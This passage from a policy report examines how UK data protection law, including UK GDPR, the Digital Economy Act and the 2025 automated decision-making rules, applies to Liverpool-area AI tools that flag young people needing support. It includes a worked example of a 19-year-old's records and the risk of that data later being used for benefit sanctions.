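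For young adults, the partners might use the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets listed public bodies share data for approved purposes. One approved purpose is helping people who face several disadvantages at once. That could cover a 22-year-old who is out of work, in debt and about to lose her home, but probably not one who is only out of work. The government left NHS bodies in England off the list when it set up this power. The legislation due after the White Paper could allow data sharing for everyone aged 18 to 24, though probably too late for this partnership.

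The UK GDPR sets stricter rules for health data, which it classes as special category data along with information about ethnicity, religion and a few other subjects. An organisation needs a second legal justification to use such data. Doctors and other NHS staff owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality, so a GP treating a patient for depression cannot normally tell a careers service about it unless the patient agrees.

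Even without NHS records, the tool could use health data. A benefit claim can show that someone is too ill to work, and a school record can show that they had a plan for substantial special needs. If i.AI used either in a risk score, the stricter rules for health data would apply.

### Data protection impact assessments

The partners have promised privacy assessments, but the law already requires most of what they promised. An organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment before processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Combining the records of thousands of young people to profile them would almost certainly require one.

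In the assessment, the organisation must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator, which can take eight weeks or longer, before it starts processing the data. That is a large part of a 12-month project, so the engineers have good reason to begin the assessment before they write any code.

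The most useful test here is whether the data processing is "necessary". The Wisconsin research suggested that choosing which schools to help might do nearly as much good as scoring individual pupils. If a comparison using anonymised local records gave the same result, the partners would struggle to argue that they needed an identifiable file on every teenager. The assessment should also consider the simpler version of the advisers' tool, which shows records on one screen without calculating a score.

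Organisations have no general duty to publish these assessments. The Liverpool partners could still publish theirs in the Charter's public register, leaving out security details.

Each council would also need to understand the tool well enough to answer for it. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the organisation that uses a tool to make a decision about someone is responsible under the rules on automated decisions, whoever built the tool. Knowsley could not blame i.AI for an unlawful decision, particularly a year after i.AI's engineers had left. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

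### When software makes the decision

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The old law banned software from making important decisions alone, with some exceptions. The new law generally allows such decisions but gives people rights to challenge them, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

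Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains that the new rules apply only to significant, solely automated decisions about a person. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly serious effect on someone's life, and solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Anyone judging whether a human's involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same test.

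Where the rules apply, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets out these safeguards in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over from the ICO as data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

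Arnold & Porter summarise the ICO's draft view of meaningful human involvement as an active review before the decision takes effect, not a token sign-off. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports inconsistent practice among organisations. The regulator's research on recruitment found that many employers were probably letting software alone decide about job applicants, and that several didn't know or admit it. A council could easily make the same mistake with a list sorted by software.

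i.AI's engineers will start work while the regulator's guidance is still changing. It consulted on the draft from March to May 2026, and lawyers expected a final version that summer. The regulator's timetable, ICO's *Technology*, now gives winter 2026, and on 13 November the guidance was still "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, and it must include a part on children's data, which will matter for 16 and 17-year-olds. The partners should leave some time in the second half of the year to adjust the tools to it.

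### One 19-year-old's records

Suppose a 19-year-old in St Helens dropped out of college in March. She claims Universal Credit, and her GP is treating her for depression. A new tool combines her records and flags her name on a council adviser's screen.

The council would need a legal route to each record.

| Record | Who holds it | Most likely legal route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School results and college attendance | Her school and college | The council's services for people aged 13 to 19 | The route closes for most people at 20 |
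| Universal Credit claim | Department for Work and Pensions | Supply of benefit information for the same services | The claim may reveal her illness |
| Treatment for depression | Her GP | Her explicit agreement | She has to know about the tool first |

The council probably shouldn't include her health record. To get it lawfully, someone would have to contact her and ask for it, and an adviser could ask how she is instead. The council could flag her using the college and benefit records alone. i.AI's engineers could help build and run the tool, but they would normally have to handle her data on the council's instructions and under a written contract. They could not take a copy to develop a tool for another region without a separate legal basis.

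An organisation that gets her data from elsewhere must normally tell her who is using it, where it came from, what it is for and what rights she has. It must do this within a month at most, or when it first contacts her if that is sooner. There are exceptions, for example where telling people would take disproportionate effort, but a council that plans to phone her would find it hard to argue that it couldn't tell her why. Sending a letter is risky because, if the college's address for her is out of date, her stepfather could read it and learn that she has dropped out and is claiming benefits.

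The flag itself is a form of profiling. The ICO's *What is ADM* gives the example of an insurer that profiles a customer by calculating a risk score, then makes an automated decision if it uses the score to set the premium without meaningful human involvement. Whether the 19-year-old's flag also leads to an automated decision depends on what the adviser does with it.

If an adviser reads a young person's file, phones them and agrees on a plan with them, a human has made the decision. The rules on automated decisions then don't apply, although the rest of data protection law does.

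The outcome is less clear if the software ranks her too low for a busy adviser to reach her name. The adviser never opens her file, so no human is involved in the decision not to help her. The regulator proposes a broad meaning of "decision", which could well include this. The decision might not be significant if she only misses a phone call about college courses, but it could be if she misses a place on a guaranteed job scheme. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* also warns that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for someone at risk, such as a child. It is safest to assume that a ranking counts as an automated decision if it determines who gets something valuable and nobody looks at the people at the bottom.

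Health data would make this much more serious. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the law strictly limits the use of special category data, which includes health data, in automated decisions. If her illness had affected her ranking, the council would generally need her explicit consent or specific legal authority for the decision. The promise that trained professionals will always decide would not help the council if no professional had seen her name.

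The council could avoid most of these problems by having the adviser work through the top of the list while a colleague, who can move people up, reviews a random sample of the rest each week. The council would also learn from these reviews how often the ranking was wrong.

If she found out about the flag and disliked it, she could ask the council for a copy of her data, which it must normally supply within a month. She could have mistakes corrected, but they could return with the next update unless the correction also reached the college or department that made them. She could also object to the council using her data. Because the council relies on public task as its legal basis, it would then have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons to continue. Under the Charter, she could opt out without giving a reason.

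If the council refused, she could complain to it formally. It must now have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge hers within 30 days. She could then complain to the regulator, but that might not help. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics had accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action. She could go to court as a last resort, but few 19-year-olds on Universal Credit will sue a council over a flag. The contact named under the Charter may be more use to her than any of her legal rights, if that person responds.

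### Data gathered for help and used for sanctions

The most serious privacy objection is that public bodies could later cut young people's benefits using data gathered to help them. A benefit sanction reduces someone's payments because they failed to do something the benefits system required, such as attending an appointment.

A joined record could show that the 19-year-old left her course without giving a reason, missed two calls from an adviser and told a chatbot that she had stopped applying for jobs. An adviser would see these as signs that she needs more help, but an official checking whether she has met her commitments could treat them as evidence against her.

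Nobody has announced a plan to use the Liverpool tools in this way. But the Department for Work and Pensions, which helped to announce them, will use its new jobs service to check whether claimants are meeting their commitments, and ministers expect young people to take up support. A young person could reasonably think the Liverpool tools might be used for similar checks. If enough of them do, they will stop being honest with advisers, and the tools will fail to do their job.

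Data protection law gives some protection. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose can't normally use it for an incompatible one, and moving from support to punishment looks incompatible. The Digital Economy Act also restricts the reuse of data shared under it, but it has exceptions, including one for preventing crimes such as benefit fraud. The larger weakness is that a future government could pass a law requiring councils to hand over the records, whatever Narayan or Rotheram has promised.

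Residents discussed purpose limitation, but the Charter's final principles do not explicitly include it, as Beckett and Fryer-Smith noted. It applies indirectly, because signatories have to follow the UK GDPR. It would be sensible for the 2027 review to add a clear sentence saying that data collected to help people will not be used for enforcement.

Supporters of joined records can reasonably reply that officials sometimes impose sanctions because they know too little about a claimant. If a work coach could see that the 19-year-old was ill, he might not require her to attend a group session, which could prevent an unfair sanction. But she could get the same protection by choosing, with her adviser's help, what to tell the work coach, and she would keep control of everything else.

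The partners have offered data-sharing agreements, privacy assessments and human decisions as safeguards. Human decisions do little to address this objection, because a human official can impose a sanction too. The data-sharing agreements could do much more, depending on their terms. They could bar the Department for Work and Pensions from seeing flags, advisers' notes and chatbot conversations, and bar everyone from using them in decisions about sanctions. They could also require councils to log who opens each record and to delete flags after a few months.

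Of these measures, only deletion would still protect her if the law changed, because a council cannot hand over a record it no longer has. The others would at least force a future government to break a published promise openly. The partners should publish the agreements before any records are transferred, because young people will have to decide what to tell an adviser long before anyone can show them that the promise has been kept.
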